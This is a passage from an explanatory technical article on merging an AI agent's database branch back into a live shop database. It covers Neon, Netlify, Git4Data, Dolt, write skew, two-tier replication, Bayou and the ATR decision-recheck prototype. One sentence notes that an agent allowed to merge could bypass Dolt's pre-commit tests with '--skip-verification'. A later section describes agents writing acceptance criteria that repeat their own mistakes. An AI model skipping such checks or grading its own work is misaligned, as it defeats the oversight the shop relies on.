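New orders are the easiest changes to carry over. The shop also has to copy the lines of each order, reduce the stock and repeat any changes to older rows, such as cancellations. If the agent has split the address column into street and city, somebody has to convert each address from that morning. Deletions are especially easy to miss because they leave no row to copy. A customer who deleted her account at 11:00 has one again until somebody compares the "(old)" branch with the data from 10:00 and deletes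 the account again.

The team should recover the last 10 orders before deleting the "(old)" branch. Neon's guides advise users to delete that branch once they have checked the new version, to save storage costs. But a quick check could easily miss the lost orders, since the website works and the agent's changes are there. Neon's *Roadmap* (November 2026) lists the recovery of deleted branches as a planned feature, so deleting the branch now could make the loss permanent.

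Netlify's own tool instead keeps the live database and copies only selected rows into it from the branch. Netlify suggests using it when, for example, an agent has imported a spreadsheet on a branch. The user ticks the new or modified rows to apply, and Netlify writes them all in one transaction. The tool never deletes live rows, so the 240 orders would stay in the live database.

The tool is limited to 20 tables and about 50,000 rows, and it can't apply rows to a table whose columns differ between the two databases. It compares the branch only with the current live data, not with the version they both started from. If the manager corrects a price on the live database and the agent doesn't change that price on the branch, the tool lists the product as modified on the branch. A user who ticks it would restore the wrong price.

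## Git4Data and Dolt: merging the copy and the live database row by row

Unlike Netlify's tool, Dolt and Git4Data can do a three-way merge. They compare the copy and the live database with the snapshot both started from, work out which side made each change, and combine the changes. Gou and colleagues built Git4Data into MatrixOne, a database from the company where most of them work. A merge keeps the new orders that would be lost if the copy replaced the live database, but it can also produce wrong data without reporting a conflict.

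### How a three-way merge works

In the example shop, the agent has corrected 300 prices on its copy, while the live database has gained 120 orders and the manager's two corrections. The manager gave the teapot the same price as the agent did, but put the bowl on sale.

To compare two versions, Git4Data in effect counts each row in the live table as −1 and each row in the copy as +1, then adds up the counts of identical rows. Rows that are the same in both versions add up to zero and drop out. Two rows remain for the mug, −1 for the live price of $1,250 and +1 for the copy's price of $12.50.

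This doesn't show which side changed the mug. For a merge, Git4Data therefore compares each side with the common snapshot. A minus now marks a row that one side removed and a plus marks a row that it added, so an update is one of each. Identical changes on both sides cancel out, and Git4Data matches the rest by primary key:

| Row | Snapshot | Live database | Copy | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
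| Mug | $1,250 | $1,250 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| A new order | none | added | none | kept |
| Teapot | $2,400 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Bowl | $1,800 | $15 | $18 | conflict |

A conflict arises only if both sides changed the same row in different ways or added different rows under the same new key. The user then chooses between FAIL, which cancels the merge, SKIP, which keeps the live row, and ACCEPT, which takes the copy's row. SKIP is right for the bowl because the manager chose the sale price deliberately.

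MatrixOne usually finds the common snapshot automatically. If that snapshot no longer exists, the merge uses an empty one, so every row counts as an addition. The mug's row would then conflict, although only the agent changed it. If a customer had deleted her account on the live site, the account would reappear, because her row on the copy would look new. The team should keep the starting snapshot until it has finished merging.

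### Whole rows or single values

Git4Data reports conflicts between whole rows. Suppose the products table also holds stock counts, and the shop received deliveries of 40 of the 300 products while the agent worked. All 40 rows conflict, although nobody changed their prices in the live database. SKIP would leave those prices 100 times too high, and ACCEPT would remove the deliveries from the stock counts.

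Dolt would merge these rows because it reports a conflict only if both sides changed the same column of the same row to different values, according to DoltHub's *Conflicts*. Gou and colleagues call this column-level comparison the natural next step for their system.

Dolt's finer comparison can also miss a real conflict. Suppose a kettle's ordinary price is $30 and its sale price is $20. The manager lowers the ordinary price to $24 on the live database, while the agent raises the sale price to $27 on the copy. Each change makes sense alone, but together they put the sale price above the ordinary price. Git4Data would report a conflict because both sides changed the row. Dolt would combine the two prices, and only a constraint could catch the mistake.

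The two systems also handle schema changes differently. Git4Data needs compatible schemas, so an agent that has added a column to the orders table may be unable to merge it. Dolt can merge many schema changes, but if the schemas conflict, choosing one side takes that side's entire table, including its rows, according to DoltHub's *Merges*. If the team chose the agent's version of the orders table, the 120 new orders would disappear from the live table, as they would if the copy replaced it, and remain only in Dolt's history.

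### Tables without a primary key

A primary key shows that the bowl at $1,800 and the bowl at $15 are two versions of the same row. Without one, a price change looks like the removal of one row and the addition of an unrelated row. In that case, Git4Data matches added rows by all their values and removed rows by their physical position in storage.

Suppose the products table has no primary key. The bowl's $1,800 row is deleted in both the live database and the copy, then a $15 row is added in the live database and an $18 row in the copy. Dolt reports a conflict in such a table only if one side deletes a row that the other adds. That didn't happen here, so the merged table lists the bowl twice, at $15 and at $18. Git4Data's published rules seem to allow the same result.

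Git4Data can also lose a row. If the copy and the live database each add a row that reads "kettle, 1 sold", Git4Data treats the two rows as the same change and keeps one, so the shop has a record of only one of the two sales.

### How fast Git4Data merges

Gou and colleagues changed random rows on their 0.2-second clones of a 100 GB table, compared each clone with the original and merged the changes back. These are the times in seconds for a table with a primary key:

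| Rows changed | Git4Data diff | Plain SQL diff | Git4Data merge | Plain SQL merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 316 | 0.35 | 322 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 418 | 0.97 | 413 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 429 | 8.0 | 443 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 432 | 16 | 471 |

Git4Data is faster because MatrixOne never overwrites stored data, so it reads only what each side has written since the snapshot, whereas the SQL query reads both tables in full. Without a primary key, merging 10,000 changed rows took 23 seconds, merging 100,000 took only 12, and merging a million took 69. Gou and colleagues attribute such uneven timings to extra lookups of deleted rows.

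The plain SQL merge deletes and inserts rows until the original matches the clone. Because it is not a three-way merge, it would undo other people's changes on a busy table. This didn't matter in the test because nobody else was changing the original. In a further test with four people's branches, two branches changed some of the same rows. Git4Data was again much faster, but the test resolved every conflict with ACCEPT and didn't check whether that was the right choice.

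Gou and colleagues also ran four BranchBench workloads with five agents taking 20 steps each, and Git4Data was 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt. Data cleaning, for example, took 59 seconds on Git4Data and 1,084 seconds on Dolt. With ten times as much data, two workloads took about three times as long, but failure reproduction took 13 times as long because it rewrites the whole table.

They attribute Dolt's times to its comparing the contents of tables, which they say slows branch operations as tables grow. This is hard to reconcile with Dolt's design, which lets it skip the parts of two branches that match. Slow queries like those DoltHub found in Doltgres may partly explain the times.

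All these results measure speed, not whether the merged data are correct. BranchBench can't measure correctness either, because Ang and colleagues assume that nobody else is using the database.

### A conflict that neither side should win

Suppose the snapshot shows 10 kettles in stock, but a warehouse count has found 12. The agent adds the missing 2 on its copy. Meanwhile, a customer buys 3 on the live site, which leaves 7 there. The right number is 10 − 3 + 2 = 9.

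SKIP gives 7, so the shop has two kettles it can't sell. ACCEPT gives 12, so the shop may sell three kettles it doesn't have. FAIL leaves the live number at 7 until somebody repeats the correction.

ACCEPT causes what *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls a lost update, in which one change overwrites another because it was based on an older read of the data. The paper also describes how snapshot isolation prevents this for ordinary transactions. Each transaction works from a snapshot of the data and can commit only if no other transaction has changed the same data in the meantime. FAIL applies the same rule to a merge.

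Dolt puts each conflict in a table that shows the value in the snapshot ("base"), on the live side ("our") and on the copy ("their"). A team can then add the two changes together:

```sql
UPDATE dolt_conflicts_products
SET our_stock = our_stock + their_stock - base_stock;
DELETE FROM dolt_conflicts_products;
```

The first command sets the stock to 7 + 12 − 10 = 9, and the second marks the conflict as resolved in Dolt. The formula works for changes to a count but not for prices. It would set the bowl's price to 15 + 18 − 1,800, or minus $1,767. It would also be wrong for the kettles if the warehouse count came after the sale.

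DoltHub's *Conflicts in the Wild* (2026) reports that few users write such code. Most programs that hit a conflict abandon the merge, fetch the latest data and redo their change. Others keep one side and leave the conflict for a nightly process or a person to examine. DoltHub says conflicts are rare because its users plan for them, for example by letting only one program write to each row and by keeping branches short-lived so that the two sides have less time to diverge.

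DoltHub had not yet seen anyone use an agent to resolve conflicts. It suggests that the agent write its proposed resolution to a separate table, with an explanation, for a person or a more trusted agent to approve. This could work for the bowl if the agent can find out about the sale. For the kettles, the agent would need to know when the count took place.

### Two changes that look like one

Some lost updates don't produce a conflict. Suppose a customer buys one kettle on the live site, and the agent removes one damaged kettle on the copy. The stock falls from 10 to 9 in both databases. Git4Data and Dolt both treat this as the same change and keep 9, but the shop has only 8 kettles left. FAIL doesn't help, because there is no conflict.

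The teapot's price also changed in the same way on both sides, and the merge handled that correctly, because two people can make the same correction to a price. Two removals from stock are separate events, so both must be counted.

The shop can avoid this problem by recording each movement of stock as a new row with its own ID, such as "1 sold" or "1 damaged", and adding up these rows to get the stock count. A merge then keeps both rows, so the count is 8 rather than 9 as in the earlier example. DoltHub's *Announcing* (2026) uses this design for a table of share trades, in which the cash balance is the sum of all deposits, purchases and sales.

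But now the two sides never change the same row, even when they spend the same money. This design prevents lost updates but makes the shop more vulnerable to another kind of error.

### Write skew

A bank lets either of a customer's two accounts go below zero as long as their sum doesn't. At the snapshot, the accounts hold 70 and 80. The live side then takes 100 from the first account, and the copy takes 100 from the second:

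| | First account | Second account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Live database | −30 | 80 | 50 |
| Copy | 70 | −20 | 50 |
| Merged | −30 | −20 | −50 |

Each side satisfies the rule, but the merged data violate it. FAIL, SKIP and ACCEPT all give the same result because no rows conflict. Berenson and colleagues named this fault write skew and illustrated it with the same kind of bank rule. Snapshot isolation doesn't prevent it, because the two transactions write to different rows.

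They also describe a list of tasks that may not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine. The same fault left the shop's delivery van with 22 orders and room for 20.

Write skew still causes trouble in new databases. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a description of Amazon's distributed database, acknowledges that write skew limits the business rules transactions can enforce. It recommends designing tables so that two transactions that would together break a rule must write to the same row. For example, the bank could store the two accounts' combined balance in an extra row, which every withdrawal would have to update.

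This solution can fail in a three-way merge. Each withdrawal lowers the stored sum from 150 to 50, so the two changes are identical and there is still no conflict. The bank could add a column with the ID of the latest withdrawal, which would differ between the two sides. Git4Data and Dolt would then report a conflict, unless the team lets SKIP or ACCEPT settle it automatically.

The other workaround in *Aurora DSQL* is the SQL option `FOR UPDATE`, which makes the database's conflict check at commit include the rows a transaction read. A three-way merge can't check reads, because it compares only what each side changed.

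### Checking the merged data

Constraints normally block an invalid write when it is attempted. Dolt merges stored data directly instead of rerunning the commands that produced it, so a merge can break a constraint that both the copy and the live database obeyed. For example, the agent might delete a discontinued product from the copy while a customer orders it on the live site. The merged database would then contain an order for a deleted product. DoltHub's *Constraints* warns that a merge also skips automatic clean-up rules, such as deleting everything that refers to a deleted row.

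Dolt therefore checks the merged data and, according to DoltHub's *Dolt System Tables*, reports four kinds of violation: broken foreign keys, duplicates in a column that must be unique, broken check constraints and missing required values. By default, the team has to fix these before committing the merge. A constraint that the sale price must be below the ordinary price would catch the mistake with the kettle.

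A check constraint looks at one row at a time, so it can't enforce the bank's rule. Since February 2026, Dolt has been able to run a team's own test queries before each Dolt commit, including a merge, and refuse the commit if a test fails. The bank could use this query and require the answer to be zero:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT customer FROM accounts
  GROUP BY customer HAVING SUM(balance) < 0
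) AS overdrawn;
```

The test would block the merge that leaves the customer's balance at −50. The live withdrawal has already happened, so the agent's withdrawal has to be dropped.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. In DoltHub's own demonstration, the first version let through a purchase of $1 worth of shares for 99 cents because it compared the two previous commits instead of checking the pending one. The corrected version requires each commit to add exactly two rows, one for the shares and one for the cash, so it would reject the merge of a branch with two valid trades. A test of the resulting data, like the bank's query, avoids both problems.

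Users can also skip the tests for a single merge with the `--skip-verification` option. An agent with permission to merge could do this too, so it is safer to give that permission only to a person or a separate program.

The tests matter more when several agents work at once because, as Liu and colleagues point out, each branch must be compatible with the other branches as well as with the live data. Suppose the van has 15 orders and three agents each add 2 on separate branches. If the shop merges one branch at a time and runs the test after each merge, the first two merges bring the total to 17 and then 19. The test blocks the third, which would have brought the total to 21.

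A merge can be checked only against rules that someone has written down. Suppose an employee sends a customer a $20 voucher for a complaint, and an agent working through old complaints creates another voucher for the same complaint on its copy. Everyone at the shop knows that each complaint gets one voucher, but the database doesn't contain this rule. Because the two vouchers are separate rows, the merge keeps both.

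A formal proof can't remove this limitation. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its framework for agents is free of write skew, which it defines as a state that breaks one of the declared rules, so the proof doesn't cover the voucher. A reviewer might catch the problem if the diff also showed changes to the same customer's records in the live database since the snapshot.

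Merged rows may also depend on data outside the database. If the agent has replaced 50 product photos, the new rows are useless until the new files are in place. *Chronos* (2026) describes a system that merges changes to tables, files and a search index together. The system publishes the result only after every data store confirms it has saved its part, so customers never see the new rows without the new photos.

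### Is merging too dangerous?

The kettle and bank account examples support Neon's view that merging diverged databases isn't well-defined. But a merge would have kept the 240 orders that replacement removed, and it would have made mistakes only in data that both sides had changed or that some rule connects. FAIL and a good set of tests would stop the merge before many of those mistakes reached customers.

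One advantage of Neon is that its errors are easier to notice than those a merge lets through. Customers will soon complain about 240 missing orders, but a stock figure that is off by one might go unnoticed until the next warehouse count.

The risk also depends on the table. Supplier prices and product descriptions suit merging because few rules connect one product to another. Merging is a poor choice for bank balances and delivery slots, where almost every change affects how much is left for everyone else.

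### Bauplan: testing a branch before publishing it

Bauplan merges branches routinely, but mostly for tables that programs generate from other data, such as a daily sales summary. In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that Bauplan automatically branches, tests and merges for every run of such a program, and that all the run's new tables appear at once.

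In production, Sheng and colleagues found about ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts. They explain that conflicts arise only when people or agents change the code behind the tables at the same time. This is good evidence that merging can be routine for generated tables. But they didn't count wrong tables, which write skew can produce without causing a conflict.

For their prototype with repair agents, Tagliabue and Greco deliberately broke a data pipeline by using incompatible versions of two software packages. A verifier, a small program written by the data's owner, had to approve each repaired branch before the merge. Success rates varied greatly between models, but even failed attempts, such as those by GPT-5-mini, didn't disrupt the platform. They simulated only one fault and present the test as a demonstration, not a full benchmark. They claim that agents can't publish silent bugs,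 "no more than humans can", which is true only if the verifier catches them.

The example shop could use this method for its sales reports but probably not for its orders. Sheng and colleagues say the method may be less suitable for very frequent or small updates. The shop can also easily replace a bad sales report by running the program again, but no program can regenerate a customer's order.

Because the tests run before the merge, they can miss errors that the merge creates. Suppose one agent updates the table of wholesale costs while another updates the table of discounts. Each branch passes a test that no product sells below cost, because each still has the old version of the table the other agent changed. After both merges, some products may sell below cost. Dolt's tests would catch this because they run on the merged data.

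A team can close the gap by bringing the latest production data into the branch, testing again, and publishing only if production hasn't changed in the meantime. Git users call this last step a fast-forward merge. This process is easy when production changes once an hour, but the example shop takes two orders a minute, so a 15-second test would have about a 60% chance of finishing before the next order arrived. If an order arrived first, the shop would have to bring it into the branch and test again.

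## Two-tier replication: re-running work done on a copy

A row merge starts from the data each side ended up with, which doesn't show whether two stock counts of 9 reflect one event or two. The alternative is to re-run the agent's operations on the live database. Database researchers developed this method in the 1990s for laptop users who changed a copy of the company's data while traveling and connected to the network perhaps once a day.

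*The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the problem with the example of a married couple who share a bank account holding $1,000. They have two checkbooks, each with its own record of the balance. If both partners write checks for the full $1,000, neither checkbook shows a problem, but together they have spent $2,000. The bank protects itself by treating its own ledger as the only one that counts and rejecting any check that would overdraw the account. The paper proposes a similar solution for databases.

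Gray and colleagues also warn that systems in which anyone can change any copy work well in a demonstration but break down as they grow. They support this with an estimate of how often changes to different copies conflict.

### How often copies collide

Suppose the example shop's database has grown to 1,000,000 rows. In one hour, an agent changes 1,000 rows on its copy, while customers and staff change 7,200 rows in the live database. If the changes fall evenly, any given row has a 0.72% chance of having changed in the live database. About 7 of the agent's 1,000 rows will therefore have changed on both sides. In general:

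overlaps ≈ (a × t) × (u × t) / D

Here a is the number of rows the agent changes per hour, u is the number live users change per hour, t is the hours since the team made the copy, and D is the number of rows in the database. Time appears twice because both sides keep making changes. After two hours at the same rates, the formula gives about 29 overlaps (2,000 × 14,400 / 1,000,000), four times as many as after one hour.

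The paper's own formula assumes that all copies are equally busy:

P(collision) ≈ Nodes × (Disconnect_Time × TPS × Actions)² / DB_Size

Nodes is the number of copies, Disconnect_Time is the time each copy spends cut off, TPS is the transactions per second on each copy, Actions is the number of updates in a transaction, and DB_Size is the number of items in the database. The part in brackets is the number of items that one copy changes while it is cut off.

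Gray and colleagues' formula rounds the number of other copies, Nodes − 1, up to Nodes. This makes little difference with 50 laptops but doubles the answer with only one copy and one live database. They also call the result a probability, which is accurate only when the result is far below 1. The shop's 7.2 is an average number of overlaps, and the chance of having none is less than 0.1%.

Both formulas count only changes to the same row and leave out reads, so they miss write skew, such as the two withdrawals that together overdrew a customer's accounts. This matters for agents because they read very broadly, as Lyu and colleagues observe. If the shop's agent reads 50,000 rows to change 1,000, about 360 of the rows it read will have changed an hour later, though most of those changes won't affect its task.

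### Busy rows, slow reviews and many agents

The estimate of 7 overlaps assumes that changes are spread evenly across the rows, which they rarely are. Suppose 10% of the rows receive 90% of the changes on both sides, as might happen if the agent corrects the stock of bestsellers. The expected number of overlaps among those 100,000 busy rows after an hour is then 900 × 6,480 / 100,000, or about 58. If the agent works only on the other 900,000 rows, perhaps tidying the addresses on old orders, it can expect fewer than one.

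The shop can't ask its customers to slow down, but it can control how long a copy lives and how many rows the agent changes. These are the expected overlaps for the original example, with changes spread evenly:

| How the agent works | Expected overlaps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rows in one hour, promoted at once | 7 |
| 500 rows in one hour, promoted at once | 4 |
| 2,000 rows in two hours, promoted at once | 29 |
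| The same 2,000 rows on eight fresh copies, 15 minutes each | 4 |
| 1,000 rows in one hour, then five hours waiting for a reviewer | 43 |

The practical rule is therefore to keep copies short-lived and changes small. Splitting a long task into eight parts reduces the overlaps to an eighth, provided the team promotes each part before making the next copy. The last row shows that a slow review can cause more conflicts than slow work, because the live database keeps changing after the agent has stopped.

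Adding agents also creates conflicts between the agents themselves. Suppose ten agents each change 1,000 rows on separate copies in the same hour, and the shop wants to keep all their work. It can expect 72 overlaps with the live users' changes, plus about 45 between agents, because there are 45 pairs of agents and each pair has about one overlap. With 100 agents, the two figures are 720 and about 4,950, so most conflicts are between agents. In the paper's model too, ten times as many disconnected copies need about a hundred times as much reconciliation.

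Liu and colleagues suggest that older systems such as Bayou could inspire ways to reconcile so many branches, but they think agents will need new methods. They also describe agents that open thousands of nearly identical branches and discard all but one. The discarded branches cause no conflicts because nobody promotes them, so the shop should count only the branches it wants to keep when estimating conflicts.

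### Sending back the operations

Gray and colleagues call their remedy two-tier replication. One tier consists of servers that are always connected and hold the official data. The other consists of laptops, whose changes remain tentative until a server has accepted them. Applied to an agent's copy, the process works like this:

1. The agent works on its copy. The software records each operation and its inputs, along with a test that the result must pass, called the acceptance criterion.
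2. At promotion, the team sends the recorded operations to the live database. It doesn't send the changed rows.
3. The live database runs each operation again on the current data, in the original order.
4. If the result meets the criterion, the database keeps it. If not, the database undoes that operation and reports why it failed.
5. The team refreshes the copy from the live database.

The agent may have needed an hour to decide what to do, but each operation takes only milliseconds to repeat. The live database therefore doesn't need to hold locks while the agent works or while its changes wait for review.

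The result depends on how the agent expresses its change. In the earlier stock example, the copy showed 10 kettles, a warehouse count found 12, and customers bought 3 on the live site in the meantime. The agent could record its correction in either of these ways:

```sql
-- Gives 12, which is wrong
UPDATE products SET stock = 12 WHERE name = 'kettle';

-- Gives 7 + 2 = 9, which is right
UPDATE products SET stock = stock + 2 WHERE name = 'kettle';
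```

Gray and colleagues make the same point with a bank account, where the operation should be "Debit the account by $50" rather than a change from $200 to $150. Additions and subtractions commute, meaning they give the same result in any order. If all operations commute and none fails its criterion, there is nothing to reconcile.

Many operations don't commute. If one agent raises a $20 price by 10% and another takes $2 off, the price ends up at $20.00 or $19.80, depending on which agent goes first. Lyu and colleagues say most business logic doesn't commute. Two-tier replication still gives a consistent result because the live database runs the operations one at a time, each starting from the result of the last, though the result may not be the price the shop wanted.

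"Add 2", unlike "set to 12", can also cause an error if it is sent twice. If the connection fails and the software resends the operation, the shop's records could show 11 kettles instead of 9. Each operation therefore needs its own ID so that the live database can detect and ignore repeats.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

The paper's examples of acceptance criteria are that a bank balance must not go below zero, that a price must not exceed the one a salesman quoted, and that airline seats must be on the aisle. A criterion can also be part of the command. This one removes two damaged kettles only if the shop still has at least two:

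```sql
UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 2
WHERE name = 'kettle' AND stock >= 2;
```

If the command changes no rows, the operation has failed.

The strictest criterion requires the same result on the live data as on the copy. This works well for the 300 wrong prices. Dividing the mug's $1,250 by 100 gives $12.50 in both places, so the live database accepts the correction. The manager has already changed the bowl's live price from $1,800 to $15, so dividing it by 100 would give 15 cents instead of the $18 on the copy. The live database rejects that correction and keeps the manager's price. The agent should send each product's correction as a separate operation, because if they were all in one, the bowl would cause all 300 to fail.

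The same criterion would be a mistake for stock, because it would reject the correct count of 9 kettles when the copy showed 12. Gray and colleagues likewise think rejecting every difference is probably too pessimistic, and leave the choice of criterion to the programmer.

With suitable operations and criteria, re-running handles several cases that cause trouble for a row merge:

| Agent's operation on the copy | Change in the live database | Row merge | Re-run |
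|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 kettles to the count | 3 kettles sold | conflict | 9, correct |
| Remove 1 damaged kettle | 1 kettle sold | 9, wrong | 8, correct |
| Withdraw 100 from the second account | 100 withdrawn from the first | sum of −50, no conflict | rejected |
| Divide the bowl's price by 100 | manager sets a sale price | conflict | rejected, sale price kept |

The second case is the most useful, because a merge gets it wrong without warning. The third works only if somebody has written the criterion that the combined balance of the customer's two accounts must not be negative.

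Another of the paper's rules prevents agents from building on each other's unfinished work. A tentative operation may use only data whose official version is on the servers or on the same laptop. An agent that starts from another agent's unapproved branch, as in the failure that Sheng and colleagues found in their formal model, may depend on data that the live database doesn't have. Under this rule, the agent would have to wait until the other agent's changes were live.

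*AgileLog* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar division of work, for data that programs store as a continuous stream of records. An agent can do its long analysis on one copy, then open a second copy to add its records. The second copy also receives the records that other programs are still adding to the main stream. After a check of both sets of records together, the system either promotes the second copy or discards it. This means the slow analysis doesn't have to happen on the copy that the system will promote. However, reads on some other copies may have to wait until the system decides.

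### Bayou's checks and alternatives

When a criterion fails in two-tier replication, the person who made the change has to revise it. Bayou, a storage system that Xerox's research center in Palo Alto built in the mid-1990s, tries to avoid this by attaching alternatives to each change. Recent papers on memory shared between agents, including *StateFuse* (2026) and *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), still cite Bayou.

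Every write in Bayou includes a dependency check, which consists of a query and its expected answer. If the query returns a different answer, Bayou runs the write's merge procedure, a small program supplied with the write that can propose another change. One of Bayou's first applications booked meeting rooms. A user could ask for 1:30 p.m. and list 3:00 p.m. or the next morning as alternatives. If all three were taken, the merge procedure recorded the failure in an error log for a person to resolve.

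The shop could use this for its delivery van, which has room for 20 orders. An agent that wants to move an order to Friday would send three things:

- **Update:** put the order on Friday's van.
- **Dependency check:** ask whether Friday's van already has 20 orders. The expected answer is no.
- **Merge procedure:** try Saturday, then Monday. If both are full, add the order to a list for the staff.

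The agent has to think of the alternatives in advance, but the shop doesn't have to call it back when Friday fills up. The check is on the space in the van rather than a particular row, so it catches a conflict that a row merge would miss. It also doesn't raise false alarms. If Friday had 15 orders when the agent looked and now has 17, there is still room.

Bayou differs from two-tier replication in where work is re-run. Any Bayou server can accept writes, and servers pass them on to each other whenever they connect. One server, the primary, decides the final order of the writes. Until it has done so, a server that receives a write that comes before ones it has already run has to undo those and run them again, so the same merge procedure may run many times on many machines. All servers must reach the same result, so Bayou doesn't let merge procedures use anything that could differ between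 machines, such as the clock.

### When a language model has to repeat its work

Using a language model to resolve conflicts would break Bayou's rule. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini merged 45 pairs of conflicting text changes, twice each with the same prompt. For 30 of the pairs, the two merged texts had less than 60% of their words in common. The test used one small, older model, and different wording can have the same meaning. But two Bayou servers that each used a model to resolve the same conflict could still end up with different data.

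Setting a model's temperature to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in its word choice, doesn't fully solve this. *MEME* (2026) explains that hosted models' answers can still vary, partly because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests saving the model's responses and reusing them.

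Two-tier replication is less sensitive to this problem because only the result on the live database counts. But the shop still has to decide whether to re-run the agent's recorded commands or the agent itself.

Recorded commands are easy to re-run, and a reviewer has already seen them. But the agent may have put old data into them. If it reads a stock count of 10 on the copy, adds 2 itself and sends "set to 12", the live database can't recover the "add 2" that the agent meant. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent a tool that takes a product and the change in its stock, and no tool for overwriting the count.

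If the agent itself runs again, it can take new data into account, but it may do something different. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 tasks ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to those tools. The variation in inputs didn't predict failure, since much of it was in details such as the wording of a search. That result is less reassuring for an agent that writes prices. The reviewer approved only the diff from the first run, so the shop would need another review or a strict criterion for the second.

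Running the agent again also uses many extra tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to conflict. When an agent had to start over after each conflict, the pairs used 1.83 times as many tokens as when the agents worked one after the other, and took slightly longer. When the system told the agent what had changed and let it repair only the affected steps, the pairs used 1.15 times as many tokens as when the agents took turns, and finished 1.4 times as fast. However, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered in 5 of 100 trials. These tasks had far more conflicts than most real work, so an agent that rarely runs into conflicts would lose much less by starting over.

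It therefore makes sense to replay the recorded commands first and return only the rejected ones to the agent, with a fresh copy of the data. In the example of the 300 prices, the agent would have to look again at only two products, the teapot and the bowl.

### A criterion that shares the agent's mistake

In the 1990s design, a programmer wrote the acceptance criteria for an application in advance. An agent may write its own criterion along with its operations, and both the criterion and the operations can contain the same error.

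Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the import affected every supplier and divides all 20,000 prices by 100. It then writes the criterion that each new price must be one hundredth of the old one and greater than zero. Every operation passes on the live database, and customers can again buy a 30-dollar kettle for 30 cents.

Research on program tests suggests that this risk is real. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, then had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. The researchers conclude that the models tend to repeat the code's mistakes in the tests.

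Both rates are low partly because the selected faults were hard to detect and most of the models were small, cheap ones. A stronger model would probably find more. But the order made a large difference, and changing it takes no extra work. Better instructions alone may not be enough, since *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults even with an explicit description of what the program should do.

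The shop should therefore set the criterion from the task description before the agent starts. For the price repair, an employee who doesn't know how the agent will do the work could still require that the operations change at most 300 products, all from the one supplier, and that no new price is below what the shop pays for the product. The live database would then reject the 20,000 changes, provided it checks the operations as a group before keeping any of them. It couldn't apply the limit of 300 by checking one product at a time.

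## ATR: checking whether a decision made on old data still holds

An acceptance criterion tests the result of re-running an operation, but a result can look right even when the reason for the operation no longer holds. If a colleague has already refunded a customer 80 pounds, a second refund of 80 pounds will still look correct. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a prototype from Huawei that stores the reasons for an agent's action as conditions a program can test, and tests them again before the agent acts. The live data keeps changing during any long pause between an agent's decision and its action, and ATR addresses this problem with or without a copy of the database.

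### Five changes to one refund

In their main example, an agent reads that an order worth 80 pounds has arrived, that the product is defective and that nobody has refunded it yet. The agent may refund up to 100 pounds. It proposes a refund and waits for approval. Any of these changes could happen during the wait:

| Change during the wait | Is the refund still justified? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
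| The customer's display name changes | Yes, but the request shows the old name | refresh |
| The limit falls from 100 to 90 | Yes, 80 is still within the limit | keep |
| Somebody corrects the record to "not defective" | No, though the complaint may need another answer | replan |
| The limit falls from 100 to 50 | No, the agent may no longer refund this much | block |
| Another worker issues the refund | No, the customer would get the money twice | block |

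All five are version conflicts, because data the agent used has changed since the agent read it. Only the last three are also decision conflicts, because they remove the justification for the refund. ATR also counts a change as a decision conflict if it leaves a condition that can no longer be tested, for example because the record of the limit is missing.

"Keep" leaves the refund as it is, "refresh" updates the name, "replan" makes the agent reconsider, and "block" stops the action. Developers choose between "replan" and "block" for each condition. After the limit falls to 50, an agent could reasonably ask a manager to approve the refund, but Lyu, Ren and colleagues treat any loss of authority as a reason to block.

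An ordinary version check would stop the refund in all five cases. This is safe but wasteful for agents, because they read so much. In the earlier example, an agent read 50,000 of the shop's rows, and about 360 changed within an hour. A version check on every row it read would almost always make the agent start again, usually unnecessarily.

### From a changed record to a pending action

ATR works like this:

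1. When the agent reads a record, ATR stores the record's identity and version number, along with a short code computed from its value.
2. Each reason for the action becomes a premise, a condition with a small program to test it. The refund has five: the order has arrived, the product is defective, nobody has refunded it, the amount is within the limit, and the agent has authority to give refunds. The model's own written explanation doesn't count as a premise.
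3. ATR links each record to the decisions that used it, and each decision to the action it led to. An index lets ATR start from a changed record and find the pending actions that depend on it.
4. When a record changes, ATR retests only the premises that the change could affect.
5. Just before the action, ATR reads all the required facts again, in case it missed a change.
6. ATR sends the action to the database with the version numbers it has just checked. The database makes the change only if they still match. Otherwise, ATR goes back to checking.

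### The gap between checking and acting

The last step is necessary because another worker could issue the refund in the few milliseconds after ATR's check. The example shop could write its refund like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 812 AND version = 12;
```

If the other worker's refund has already raised the version to 13, this command changes nothing. Lyu, Ren and colleagues ran 7,000 pairs of competing writes like this on SQLite, a small database, and exactly one write in each pair succeeded.

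However, the command protects only the order. The refund limit is in another table, so lowering it doesn't change the order's version, and the command misses the change. In a separate test, the researchers let ATR check an action, then changed an outside policy so that it no longer allowed the action. When the final write checked only the order's version, the database committed the action in all 100 runs. When the write also checked the policy's version, the database rejected the action in all 100. These runs repeat one scripted sequence, so they don't measure how often a policy changes between the check and the write in practice.

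If the limit is in the same PostgreSQL database, the shop can check both records in one short transaction:

```sql
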